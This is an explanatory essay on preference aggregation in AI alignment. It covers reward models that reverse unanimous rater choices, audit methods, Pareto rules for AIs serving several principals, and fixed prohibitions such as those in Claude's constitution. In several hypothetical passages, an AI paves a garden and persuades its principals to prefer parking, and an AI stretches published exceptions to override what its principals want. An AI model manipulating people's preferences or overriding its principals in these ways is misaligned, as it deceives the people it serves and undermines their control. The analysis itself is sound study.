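(Ge and colleagues use a similar set of six answers, but the reward they assign to the majority doesn't produce the ranking that their proof needs. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, point out the slip and note that the proof still works once someone corrects it.)

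### Using only the majority's choice

Fitting the reward to the majority's choice in each pair doesn't solve the problem. Ge and colleagues prove that a linear rule that uses only these choices must sometimes reverse a unanimous preference. They also show that the fitted reward matches the majority on every pair whenever some linear reward can. When none can, the rule has to go against at least one majority, and its data doesn't distinguish a bare majority from a unanimous one. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers reduce the raters' choices to a majority label before fitting, so they discard the information that a test for unanimity needs.

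Choosing the linear ranking that disagrees with the raters' choices as rarely as possible can also reverse unanimous preferences. Ge and colleagues therefore propose a rule that considers only linear rankings that respect every unanimous preference. Among the answers that these rankings allow in first place, it picks the one that wins the most majority contests, then fills the remaining places in the same way. The number of small optimization problems the rule has to solve grows with the square of the number of answers. Ge and colleagues present their results as theoretical and don't measure how often trained reward models violate unanimity.

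### Why more flexible models can also fail

A reversal can occur even with a single rater. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives an example in which the size of the weights is limited. For instance, suppose the rater values an answer at its clarity plus half its detail, and the squares of the two fitted weights must add up to 1.

| Answer | Detail | Clarity | Rater's value | Fitted score |
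|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.998 |
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edited | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.094 |

The rater prefers the edited answer to the plain one, but the fitted reward reverses this preference. Two of the three comparisons involve the detailed answer, which differs from the others mainly in detail, so the loss is smallest when detail gets almost all of the limited weight. Without the limit, the fitted reward could be the rater's own reward multiplied by a huge number, which would predict all three choices almost perfectly.

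Disagreement among raters can have the same effect as an explicit limit on the weights. If Ann and Bob disagree about a pair, a large gap between the two answers' scores makes one of their choices very unlikely under the model, which adds a large loss. The fit therefore keeps the weights small and gives most of the available weight to common or large differences between answers.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a more flexible reward model can still violate unanimity. Their first theorem covers rewards that are polynomials of the features, up to any fixed degree, and another covers small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded weights. In both cases, three raters and two features are enough for a reversal. The counterexamples need more answers as the model grows. The one for polynomials uses 8 at degree 2 and 112 at degree 10. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the problem extends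 to the deep networks developers use, but they haven't proved this or measured how often reversals occur.

They do prove that the right data can prevent reversals with a linear reward. We can describe each comparison by the difference between the two answers' features, which has a direction and a length. Suppose the comparisons cover all directions evenly and all have the same length. Each rater's loss then depends only on the size of the fitted weights and on how closely they point in the direction of that rater's own weights. If the fitted reward reversed a unanimous preference, we could turn its weights toward the change that everyone likes, keeping their size fixed, and bring them closer to every rater's direction. This would lower everyone's loss, so the original reward wasn't the best fit.

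If at least two raters differ, the guarantee covers both the answers in the data and answers that nobody has compared. Developers can equalize the lengths by rescaling. Unequal lengths can produce reversals even when the directions are covered evenly. Covering all directions is much harder with hundreds of features. It may require reweighting the existing comparisons or paying for new ones, and Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many a developer would need.

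### Paying for agreement with adjustments

These results assume that some linear reward can respect every unanimous preference, which may be false for real raters. Suppose three answers have 0, 1 and 2 units of detail, detail is the only feature, and every rater likes the middle answer best. A linear reward always scores one of the extreme answers at least as high as the middle one, so no method of fitting can respect the raters' preference.

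Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a separate adjustment to each answer's linear score. In the example, the linear part could give one point per unit of detail, and an adjustment of just over 1 would lift the middle answer above the longest. Their program finds the smallest total adjustment for which the scores respect every unanimous preference. The scores must also match the majority on other pairs, except where majority preferences form a cycle.

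This always works for the answers in the data, but nobody knows the right adjustment for a new answer, so only the linear part is useful in practice. The linear part may still contain reversals. Another version of the program adds a penalty when the linear part gets a pair wrong, but this makes the adjustments larger.

Nasipuri and colleagues test these methods on a dataset from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that helps people find common ground. For each question, five people ranked four statements that a language model had written. Each trial uses 500 questions and 768 features. The table shows the share of pairs that the linear part reverses.

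| Method | Unanimous pairs reversed | Other majority pairs reversed | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% | 2,979 seconds |
| Smallest adjustments | 0.65% | 1.91% | 309 seconds |
| Adjustments with a penalty for errors | 0.44% | 1.72% | 722 seconds |

The reported rates imply that about a quarter of the pairs were unanimous. With six pairs per question, each trial had roughly 750 unanimous pairs. The standard fit reversed about 17 of them, and the best repair reversed about 3. So the failure occurs with real preferences, though not often, and avoiding it took less computing time. But the methods had access to these same pairs during fitting, so the rates don't show how well the repair works on new answers.

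### Choosing answers by chance

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule that gives each of a chatbot's possible answers a probability instead of always choosing the highest-scoring one, partly so that minority opinions have some influence. The rule compares each answer with every alternative in turn and takes the smallest share of raters who prefer that answer in any of these comparisons. It then sets the probabilities in proportion to these shares.

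If every rater prefers A to B, nobody prefers B to A, so B's smallest share is 0 and the chatbot never gives B. In the example with six answers, the smallest share is 0 for the original short answer, two thirds for the long answer, and a third for each of the other four. The chatbot therefore never gives the original short answer, gives the long answer a third of the time, and gives each of the other four a sixth of the time. This respects the unanimous preference, but half the time the chatbot gives an answer that is nobody's first choice.

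Kim and colleagues measure how much proportionality reduces people's preference for the rule's choices. In a movie recommendation task based on 1,297 people's rankings, people preferred the rule's choice to a random movie 60% of the time, compared with 78% for the standard method. The gap was much smaller when they trained a language model to answer questions for readers with different levels of expertise. The trained model's answers beat the original model's 76.1% of the time, compared with 77.0% for a common alternative. They do not report how often unanimity was violated. Their theorem assumes that the rule knows the exact shares, but a language model has to estimate them for new answers, so fitting errors could reintroduce reversals.

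### Agreement among criteria

Hollender and Kraiczy are more interested in unanimity among criteria than among raters. Some developers ask whether an answer is helpful, honest and harmless, and we can treat each criterion as a voter. If answer A is better than answer B on all three, the reward model should score A higher. Unanimity is much more common among a few criteria than among a large number of people.

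Raters can all prefer A to B even when the criteria disagree. Suppose A scores 8 for helpfulness and 5 for honesty, while B scores 5 and 6, and they are equally harmless. Anyone who gives helpfulness more than a quarter of the weight prefers A, so if all the raters do, they agree on A. A developer who gives helpfulness only a fifth of the weight will rank B higher, by 5.8 to 5.6. This reversal is deliberate, and it is the kind of conflict that Kaplow and Shavell's theorem predicts for any rule that values honesty for its own sake.

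If response A is better than response B on every one of the developer's criteria, and raters care about nothing else, they will all prefer A too. A reward model that ranks B higher goes against both the raters and the developer's standards, which is hard to defend. But if raters care about something that isn't on the developer's list, such as brevity, they may all prefer B. The developer then has to decide whether the list is incomplete or the raters are wrong, so an audit should record agreement among the criteria separately from agreement among the raters.

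### How to run an audit

An auditor should show each pair of answers to several raters, who choose independently and see the two answers in random order. The auditor should record each rater's choice, not just the majority's. Some pairs should come from outside the data used to fit the reward model. Some should also differ in unusual ways, because the counterexamples suggest that reversals are most likely when two answers differ in a way that matters little elsewhere in the data.

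A small panel can agree by chance. If the population is evenly split, five raters will all choose the same answer about one time in 16. If 80% of people prefer A, five raters will all choose A a third of the time. Even if 30 raters all agree, nearly 10% of the population could disagree with them.

The auditor then counts how often the reward model scores the rejected answer higher. The number of pairs matters as much as the rate, since no reversals among 300 pairs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. The size of each score gap is also worth recording, because training magnifies large gaps more than small ones.

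A reversal can have causes other than the aggregation rule. To find the cause, the auditor can ask new raters about the reversed pairs, refit the reward model on different samples of the data, and check whether any reward of the same form respects all the unanimous preferences. For a linear reward, a standard optimization program can do the last check.

| Finding | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
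| New raters disagree about the pair | The first panel agreed by chance | Stop counting the pair as unanimous |
| Some fits reverse the pair and others don't | There are too few comparisons | Collect more comparisons of that kind |
| Every fit reverses the pair, but another reward of the same form wouldn't | The fitting method | Require the fit to respect unanimous pairs, or rebalance the data |
| No reward of that form respects all the pairs | The features leave out something that raters care about | Add features or use a more flexible model |

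The auditor also has to decide how to treat near-unanimity. Suppose each rater presses the wrong button 2% of the time. If 50 raters all prefer A, their recorded choices will be unanimous only 36% of the time, but three or fewer will appear to dissent 98% of the time. Requiring unanimous records would therefore exclude most real agreements in a panel this size. The auditor can estimate the rate of slips by repeating some questions. If the rate is 2%, raters will contradict themselves on about 4% of the repeated questions.

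If 47 of 50 raters choose A, the other three may have made slips or may really prefer B, so the auditor should ask them again. If they stand by their choice, weak Pareto doesn't apply. Halpern and colleagues show that the same comparisons can come from populations with different average utilities, because a choice between two answers doesn't show how much the person cares. Like the sick child in Pearce's example, the three may have far more at stake than the other 47. An audit should therefore report reversals of large majorities but not count them as violations of unanimity.

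### When all the raters are wrong

A reward model may be right to reverse a unanimous preference if the raters share a mistake. They may all prefer an answer because it agrees with them, or because its length makes it look thorough. Shared mistakes are especially common among unanimous choices, even when fairly rare overall.

Suppose each rater picks the better answer 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Five raters will all pick the worse answer in only about 3 pairs out of 10,000. Now suppose that in one pair in ten, the worse answer is flattering enough to fool everyone. Raters always agree on these pairs, but all five pick the better answer in only about a third of the other pairs, so about a quarter of the unanimous choices are wrong. With ten raters, about half are wrong, because a larger panel agrees less often about ordinary pairs but still always agrees about the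 flattering ones.

An auditor who treats every unanimous choice as correct would therefore push the reward model toward flattery. If a developer knows that raters overvalue length, it makes sense to correct the scores for length, even though this will reverse some unanimous preferences. But this doesn't excuse the reversals in the counterexamples, where no rater has made a mistake and the fit has no information beyond the raters' choices. A model fitted to thousands of comparisons can sometimes correct chance errors about a single pair, but if raters make the same mistake throughout the data, the model will learn it.

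As in the hemlock example, the auditor can correct the supposed mistake, perhaps by pointing out a false claim in the longer answer, and ask the raters again. If they switch to the shorter answer, the reward model was right to rank it higher. If they know that the extra length adds nothing and still prefer the longer answer, their preference is a taste rather than a false belief, and it is less clear what would justify overruling them.

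This also depends on whom the answers are for. Raters who judge answers to other people's questions are much like Nehring's trustees, so their choices matter mainly as evidence of what would serve the users. A developer who has better evidence, such as a fact check, can rely on it even if every rater disagrees. Users who judge answers to their own questions have a stronger claim to getting what they prefer, as long as the answer doesn't mislead them or harm anyone else.

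## Deciding whether an AI acting for many people should be bound

When a chatbot's reward reverses a unanimous preference, somebody gets a slightly worse answer. The stakes are higher if an AI manages a shared budget or runs a household for years. The designer of such a system has to decide whether it must always respect the unanimous preferences of its principals, the people or organizations it acts for.

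### The case for binding

If an AI can violate weak Pareto, then in some situation it will choose one option when every principal prefers another, and it is hard to say whom such a design would help.

An AI can override a unanimous preference even when its design looks harmless. Suppose an AI allocates research money for Ann and Bob, and gives double weight to whoever an illness affects more. Ann's utility is 10 for a prostate cancer cure and 15 for a breast cancer cure, while Bob's is 100 and 150. Both prefer the breast cancer cure. But the AI doubles Bob's utility for the prostate cancer cure and Ann's for the breast cancer cure, so it scores the prostate cancer cure higher, at 10 + 200 = 210 against 30 + 150 = 180.

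The online forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* discusses coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a very powerful AI should act on what people would want if they were better informed. The post applies the weak Pareto version of Harsanyi's theorem to this AI and infers that the AI must maximize a weighted sum of people's utilities. It concludes that anyone who adds a separate term for equality risks building an AI that does something all of humanity opposes.

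One commenter replies that a theorem can't oblige anyone to accept its conclusion, since a critic can always reject a premise, for instance because humans don't obey expected utility. Another suggests that extrapolating people's preferences would make them coherent before they are aggregated. But then the Pareto condition protects only the extrapolated preferences. The AI could satisfy it while doing something every living person objects to, as long as their better-informed counterparts would approve.

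A designer can also reach a weighted sum without assuming that the AI obeys expected utility theory. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers two principals who choose an AI's whole policy, its plan for how to act after anything it might observe. The AI can pick between policies at random at the start, so the attainable pairs of expected utilities form a convex set, as in Harsanyi's proof. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would be better for both principals. Critch shows that a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it maximizes some weighted sum of their expected utilities, with no negative weights.

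This result is weaker than Harsanyi's because the weights may differ from one decision problem to the next. It also offers little protection to either principal. Critch notes that a policy that serves only the first principal is Pareto optimal, although two nations would be unlikely to agree to it.

### Giving everyone a reason to take part

Principals who could refuse to share an AI will compare its policy with what they would get on their own. A commenter on the forum post imagines two agents, one that wants to turn the universe into paperclips and one that wants to turn it into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of winning, so an AI that leaves neither worse off than fighting would must give each an expected utility of at least 0.3.

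Tossing a fair coin to decide between paperclips and staples gives each agent an expected utility of 0.5, but choosing either outcome for certain gives one of them 0. The AI must therefore strictly prefer the toss to both certain outcomes. This violates expected utility theory, as Diamond's preference for tossing a coin did. A weighted sum with equal weights is indifferent between all three options, so it allows the toss but doesn't require it.

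The designers could instead toss the coin themselves and build an AI that serves only the winner. Before the toss, each agent has an expected utility of 0.5, and the finished AI maximizes expected utility. But the loser has a reason to shut the AI down, so the arrangement works only if the loser can't learn the result in time or can't act on it.

A promise to leave nobody worse off may also be undesirable. A kidnapper would be worse off if the AI freed his victim, and few people would want the AI to respect his objection. The promise therefore needs a fair starting point, which the Pareto condition doesn't provide.

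### When principals make different predictions

If people's beliefs differ, a society that satisfies the full ex ante Pareto condition has to give them different weights in different states. Critch, and later Desai, Critch and Russell in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), work out what this means for an AI that keeps making observations and choices.

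In their example, a robot will divide a cake between two people, Ann and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. The cake will look either red or green to the robot's sensor. Ann thinks it will look red with probability 0.9, and Bob thinks it will look green with probability 0.9.

| Policy | Ann expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|
| Always split the cake | 20 | 20 |
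| Give it all to Ann if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green | 27 | 27 |

Both prefer the second policy, although the color makes no difference to the cake. A robot that looks at the cake and then applies equal weights will always split it, because 20 + 20 is more than 30. Critch shows that with any fixed weights, at least one person will expect less than 27.

To be Pareto optimal by the principals' own beliefs, the AI must update their weights. It multiplies each principal's weight by the probability that principal gave to what the AI just observed, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Suppose Ann and Bob each start with a weight of 0.5, Ann gives an event a probability of 0.8, Bob gives it 0.2, and it occurs. Ann's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which rescale to 0.8 and 0.2. The table continues the calculation for an event that can recur, with the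 same probabilities each time.

| Times the event has occurred in a row | Ann's weight | Bob's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.985 | 0.015 |

The AI also uses each principal's own beliefs to judge what would be good for that principal. So even when Ann gains influence over whose interests the AI serves, it still estimates Bob's utility using his forecasts, not hers. If they had the same beliefs, the AI would always multiply both weights by the same number, so their ratio would stay fixed and the rule would reduce to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

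Desai and colleagues tried this on a simulated grid in which an AI moves one square at a time toward one of two goals. The first principal wants it to reach the first goal and believes that every move will succeed. The second wants it to reach the second goal and believes that each move fails with probability 0.2. In a run where every move succeeded, the AI started toward the second goal but turned toward the first after eight moves. The second principal had assigned those eight successes a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, so the first principal's relative weight had grown about sixfold. In a second run, where moves could fail, the first move failed. The first principal had considered this impossible, so that principal's weight fell permanently to 0.

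### Holding the loser to the bet

In effect, the AI settles a bet between its principals. Desai and colleagues simulated what the losing principal would expect at each point on the grid. The second principal's expected reward stayed high until the AI turned toward the other goal, then dropped sharply. They note that a principal in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation.

The best reason to hold Bob to the cake policy is that he wanted it. He expected 27 instead of 20, but only because the robot would also have enforced the policy against Ann. If either of them could cancel after losing, the policy would be worthless to both.

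But the Pareto condition requires this only if we apply it to the original choice of policy. Once the sensor shows red, Ann wants the whole cake and Bob wants to split it, so they no longer agree. A robot that applies the condition again after each observation may split the cake. A designer who says an AI must respect unanimous preferences therefore has to say when people must hold them.

The original agreement is also spurious in Mongin's sense. Ann's and Bob's expected payoffs from the bet add up to 54, but the bet always yields a total of 30, less than the 40 they would get from splitting the cake. The bet also fails the no-betting test, because Ann would prefer it to splitting the cake only if the probability of red were above 2/3, and Bob only if it were below 1/3. An AI bound to the full ex ante condition will arrange every bet of this kind that its principals find attractive.

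Critch assumes that each principal knows what the other believes and still doesn't want to change their own mind. This is unlikely if one of them has seen evidence that the other hasn't. The AI may also know more than either. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, remarks that in that case settling bets is worse for the group than using the AI's information. If the robot knows that its sensor nearly always shows red, it should tell Bob before he bets his share of the cake.

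Over a long period, the weights can also become extremely unequal by luck. Suppose Ann and Bob bet on 100 events, and Ann always assigns a probability of 0.8 while Bob assigns 0.2. Each event actually has an even chance of occurring, so they are equally wrong. The numbers of occurrences and non-occurrences will differ by about 8 on average, and the ratio of their weights is multiplied by 4 for each unit of that difference. A difference of 8 therefore makes one person's weight about 65,000 times the other's. An AI with such weights would sacrifice nearly anything the loser cares about to give the winner a small benefit.

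It seems reasonable to enforce a limited bet between two companies that understood the terms, just as a court would enforce their contract. It's much less reasonable for a household robot to stop giving any weight to the interests of someone who never knew about the bet. A designer could settle only the bets that principals explicitly accept and set a minimum weight for each person. The AI would then miss some policies that both people preferred at the start, but they would know that neither person's weight could fall to zero.

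### Principals with different patience

Weights can also shift when principals agree about the facts but value the future differently. In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) describe a couple, Constantine and Patience. Each day of delay multiplies the value of a benefit by 0.5 for Constantine and by 0.8 for Patience. They can have 10 units of utility each today or 15 each tomorrow. With equal weights, today's option is worth 10 + 10 = 20 and tomorrow's is worth 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so they choose today's.

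If both options come a day later, the 10 units are worth 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13, and the 15 units are worth 15 × (0.25 + 0.64) = 13.35. The couple therefore plan to wait for the larger benefit, but when the day comes they will change their minds. Jackson and Yariv prove that if people's discount factors differ, any collective utility function that respects unanimity and doesn't reverse in this way must follow one member of the group.

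An AI that resets its principals to equal weights each day can even choose an outcome that all of them like less than another available one. Suppose Ann values a benefit tomorrow at 0.5 times the same benefit today, and Bob at 0.9 times. Today the AI can give Bob 10 or Ann 9, and tomorrow it can give Ann 13 or Bob 12. It will choose the larger number each day, so Bob gets 10 today and Ann gets 13 tomorrow. From today's standpoint, that plan is worth 6.5 to Ann and 10 to Bob, while giving Ann 9 today and Bob 12 tomorrow would be worth 9 to Ann and 10.8 to Bob.

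| Plan | Worth to Ann today | Worth to Bob today |
|---|---|---|
| Bob gets 10 today and Ann gets 13 tomorrow | 6.5 | 10 |
| Ann gets 9 today and Bob gets 12 tomorrow | 9 | 10.8 |

The AI carries out the first plan, although Ann and Bob would both have preferred the second. Like the AI that weighted people by illness, it lets the relative weights vary between parts of the same problem. Viewed from today, Ann values a unit of utility tomorrow much less than Bob does, so the AI should have given Bob more weight tomorrow.

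Millner and Heal (2016) argue in *Collective Intertemporal Choice* that Jackson and Yariv's result combines two requirements. Time consistency means that a plan that is best today is still best tomorrow, and time invariance means that society evaluates the future in the same way on every date. An individual with a constant discount factor satisfies both. A group whose members discount differently can satisfy either, but not both. To be time consistent, it has to multiply each person's weight by their discount factor every day and then rescale the weights.

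| Days since the plan began | Constantine's weight | Patience's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The weights shift toward Patience, the more patient person, just as they shifted toward the better forecaster. She doesn't have to be right about anything to gain control, because she gets it in exchange for letting Constantine have more at the start.

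When training an AI, developers usually reward each action based only on the AI's current situation, ignoring what it did before. Pitis proves that such rewards can't combine the preferences of principals with different discount factors if the AI must follow expected utility theory, stick to its plans, satisfy Pareto indifference and give every principal some influence.

He illustrates the problem with an agent that can work or play each day. Play brings a reward of 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, while work brings a reward of 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9. If we add the two objectives, always working is worth 3.00, always playing is worth 1.00, and playing once before working forever is worth 3.20, the most of any plan. So the agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. But tomorrow it faces the same choice and plays again, and so ends up playing forever.

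Remembering the first day of play solves this. After one day, the weight on play falls to 0.5 and the weight on work falls to 0.9. Playing again before working would then be worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, while starting work would be worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the agent works. The reward for playing has to depend on the past, but the AI needs to store only one extra number for each principal.

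Whether to hold the impatient person to the plan depends on who made it. Millner and Heal imagine twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit equal shares of a fortune at 60. Ten years later, Ada has spent most of hers and Bertha has saved. A planner who started afresh with equal weights would give Ada some of Bertha's savings. Most people would think this unfair, because Ada has already benefited from spending early.

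The case is different if a country's citizens decide how quickly to use up an oil deposit that will last for generations. People born later never agreed to the plan and received nothing in exchange for having less influence. Pitis argues similarly against requiring later generations to carry out their ancestors' preferences.

He suggests a compromise: at every step, the AI mixes the weights carried over from the past with fresh ones. In one example, people gradually come to want a day of play every ten days. If 98% of each new weight comes from the past, the original planner gets 3.198 of a possible 3.200, and the AI still ends up playing every ten days. The original planner loses so little because he hardly cares about the distant future.

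### People left out of "everyone"

Suppose Ann and Bob's AI can drain their land onto Carol's. Ann and Bob would each gain 2 units of utility, and Carol would lose 10. If the AI must respect every preference that Ann and Bob share, it has to flood Carol's land. If its preferences must also satisfy the expected utility axioms, it maximizes a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's utilities, and Carol's loss counts only to the extent that they care about her.

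We could instead apply the condition to everyone whom the AI's actions affect. This protects Carol, because her objection breaks the unanimity. But large groups hardly ever agree unanimously about outcomes that are certain, so the condition would rarely apply and would give the AI little guidance. Limiting the condition to a smaller group would make it apply more often, but it would then ignore outsiders. It may be better to give Carol's interests weight directly and accept that the AI will sometimes overrule Ann and Bob.

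Some of those affected can't take part. Animals can't state their preferences over policies, and future people don't exist yet. The AI's choices may also determine which people will exist. The forum post assumes a fixed population, such as everyone alive now. Its critics explain that if the AI instead counts whoever exists later, people can gain influence by creating others who agree with them. If digital copies counted as people, for example, Ann could win a dispute about the garden by running a thousand copies of herself. Someone could also produce unanimity by getting rid of everyone who disagrees.

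### Preferences that the AI can change

The forum post also assumes that preferences are fixed, which is doubtful when an AI talks to its principals every day. Suppose Ann and Bob each have a utility of 0.7 for a small garden and 0.2 for parking. The AI can plant the garden, or it can pave the land and persuade them to love parking, raising its utility to 1 for each. If the AI adds up the utilities people will have after its choice, paving and persuading scores 2 and the garden scores 1.4.

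An AI that counts later preferences in this way violates weak Pareto for present preferences, since both people now prefer the garden. So the condition seems to rule out manipulation, as long as it applies to the preferences people had before the AI influenced them. But fixing those preferences permanently would prevent people from learning anything. In the village where girls had never expected to go to school, it would keep them out of school.

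We could also count a person's earlier and later selves as separate members of the group, so that the condition applies only if they agree. Ann's present self prefers the garden and her persuaded self prefers parking, so the condition doesn't apply. It also doesn't apply to the school if the girls' preferences change once they attend. This approach therefore can't distinguish manipulation from education. To do that, we have to look at how the preferences changed, for example whether the AI told the truth and whether people could hear the other side. A designer needs a separate rule against manipulation, because when an AI has influenced people, it may have produced their unanimity.

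The danger is greatest if people can't change their minds later. Suppose everyone asks an AI to take over all important decisions permanently. To respect this unanimous preference, it would have to prevent any later preference from having an effect.

### Fixed prohibitions and developers' documents

Sen's example and Kaplow and Shavell's theorem showed that respecting rights for their own sake can conflict with weak Pareto. A designer can limit the conflict by prohibiting some options and then applying a weighted sum to the rest. The AI then never chooses a permitted option when its principals all prefer another permitted one, and it overrides their unanimous preference only when the option they prefer is forbidden.

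Prohibitions also protect against false claims that everybody agrees. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves somebody who wants help with a dangerous weapon and has a convincing cover story, while one in a million involves a group with the same story and a genuine, harmless purpose. When the AI hears the story, the chance that it is true is about 1%. An AI that can't tell the two cases apart should refuse both, even though this will disappoint the honest group.

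Anthropic published a new constitution for its chatbot Claude in January 2026. The document describes the behavior the company wants and plays a part in training. One of its rules is that Claude must never give meaningful assistance with a bioweapons attack (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic calls such rules "hard constraints", and they apply even if everyone in the conversation agrees to lift them.

Anthropic counts itself among Claude's principals, along with the businesses that build products on Claude and the people who use those products. If Anthropic objects to a request, the principals aren't unanimous, so such a refusal doesn't violate the Pareto condition. But according to Lawfare, the constitution's values take precedence over other instructions from Anthropic as well as from users, so the prohibition would hold even if all three kinds of principal wanted to break it. The constitution also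 requires Claude not to "kill or disempower" humanity, according to Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026). On a natural reading, this would stop Claude from accepting a permanent transfer of power even if everyone requested it.

For most other requests, Anthropic prefers judgment to fixed rules, because a rule can work badly in a situation nobody anticipated. It gives Claude guidance on weighing helpfulness against other values, so helping people with what they want is a strong default that other considerations can override.

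Critics have questioned whose preferences such documents represent. Halpern and colleagues argue that writing a constitution only moves the aggregation problem up a level, because somebody still has to combine people's views about which principles to include, and somebody has to interpret the principles when they conflict. The legal scholar Yuval Shany observes in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that Claude's constitution generally places Anthropic's interests above those of users and operators.

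A constitution may also not apply to every customer. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, points out that Claude's constitution doesn't govern military deployments. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded access to Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the article says the constitution played no part in the dispute. If the company and the department had agreed, the people under surveillance would have been in Carol's position, outside the group whose agreement counted.

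### Axiom, veto or default

One way to make an AI respect unanimous preferences is to impose the condition as an axiom on its whole ranking, including gambles and long plans it may never face. Together with expected utility, this axiom gives Harsanyi's weighted sum. But Halpern and colleagues note that a reward model can satisfy such an axiom without producing an AI that acts on it, so the designer also has to test the AI's choices.

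When the Pareto condition is used as a veto, it applies only when the AI is about to act. The AI may rank options in any way, but it can't choose one if its principals all prefer another available option. A commenter on the forum post suggests adding such a rule to an AI that would otherwise violate the condition, and acknowledges that the AI would then no longer obey expected utility theory.

Suppose an AI follows expectational maximin, so it ranks options by the expected value of the lower utility. It can choose the two apples from before, worth (0.4, 0.4); the coin toss for a banana, worth an expected 0.5 to each person; or an unequal basket, worth (0.6, 0.3).

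| Choice between | What Ann and Bob prefer | What the AI chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Toss and apples | Both prefer the toss | Toss, because of the veto |
| Apples and basket | They disagree | Apples, by 0.4 to 0.3 |
| Basket and toss | They disagree | Basket, by 0.3 to 0 |

The AI's choices form a cycle. If it could swap one option for another repeatedly, it would go around forever.

A veto on single choices can also miss a bad plan. In the two-day example, Ann and Bob disagreed about what the AI should do each day, so a daily veto would never have applied, even though both preferred a different plan. If the AI instead checks whole policies and can choose between them at random, Critch's result applies and the AI again has to maximize a weighted sum. A veto is therefore most useful for decisions that have limited effects on each other.

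As a default, the condition requires the AI to do what its principals all want unless one of a few published exceptions applies. This leaves room for Carol and for fixed prohibitions. But an AI might stretch the exceptions, particularly if it can dismiss any preference it disagrees with as a mistake. One safeguard is to let an exception justify declining a request, but not carrying out a plan nobody asked for. If the AI refuses to help plant the hemlock, Ann and Bob can still plant it themselves. This safeguard is weaker if they need the AI, for example because it controls their water supply.

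A designer can also specify what would end each exception:

| Reason for declining | What would end the exception |
|---|---|
| The principals seem to share a factual mistake | The AI explains the mistake, they still want the same thing, and only they bear the risk |
| Somebody outside the group would suffer | That person gives informed consent |
| The AI may have produced the preference | The preference persists after the principals get independent advice |
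| A fixed prohibition applies | Nothing that the principals say during the task |
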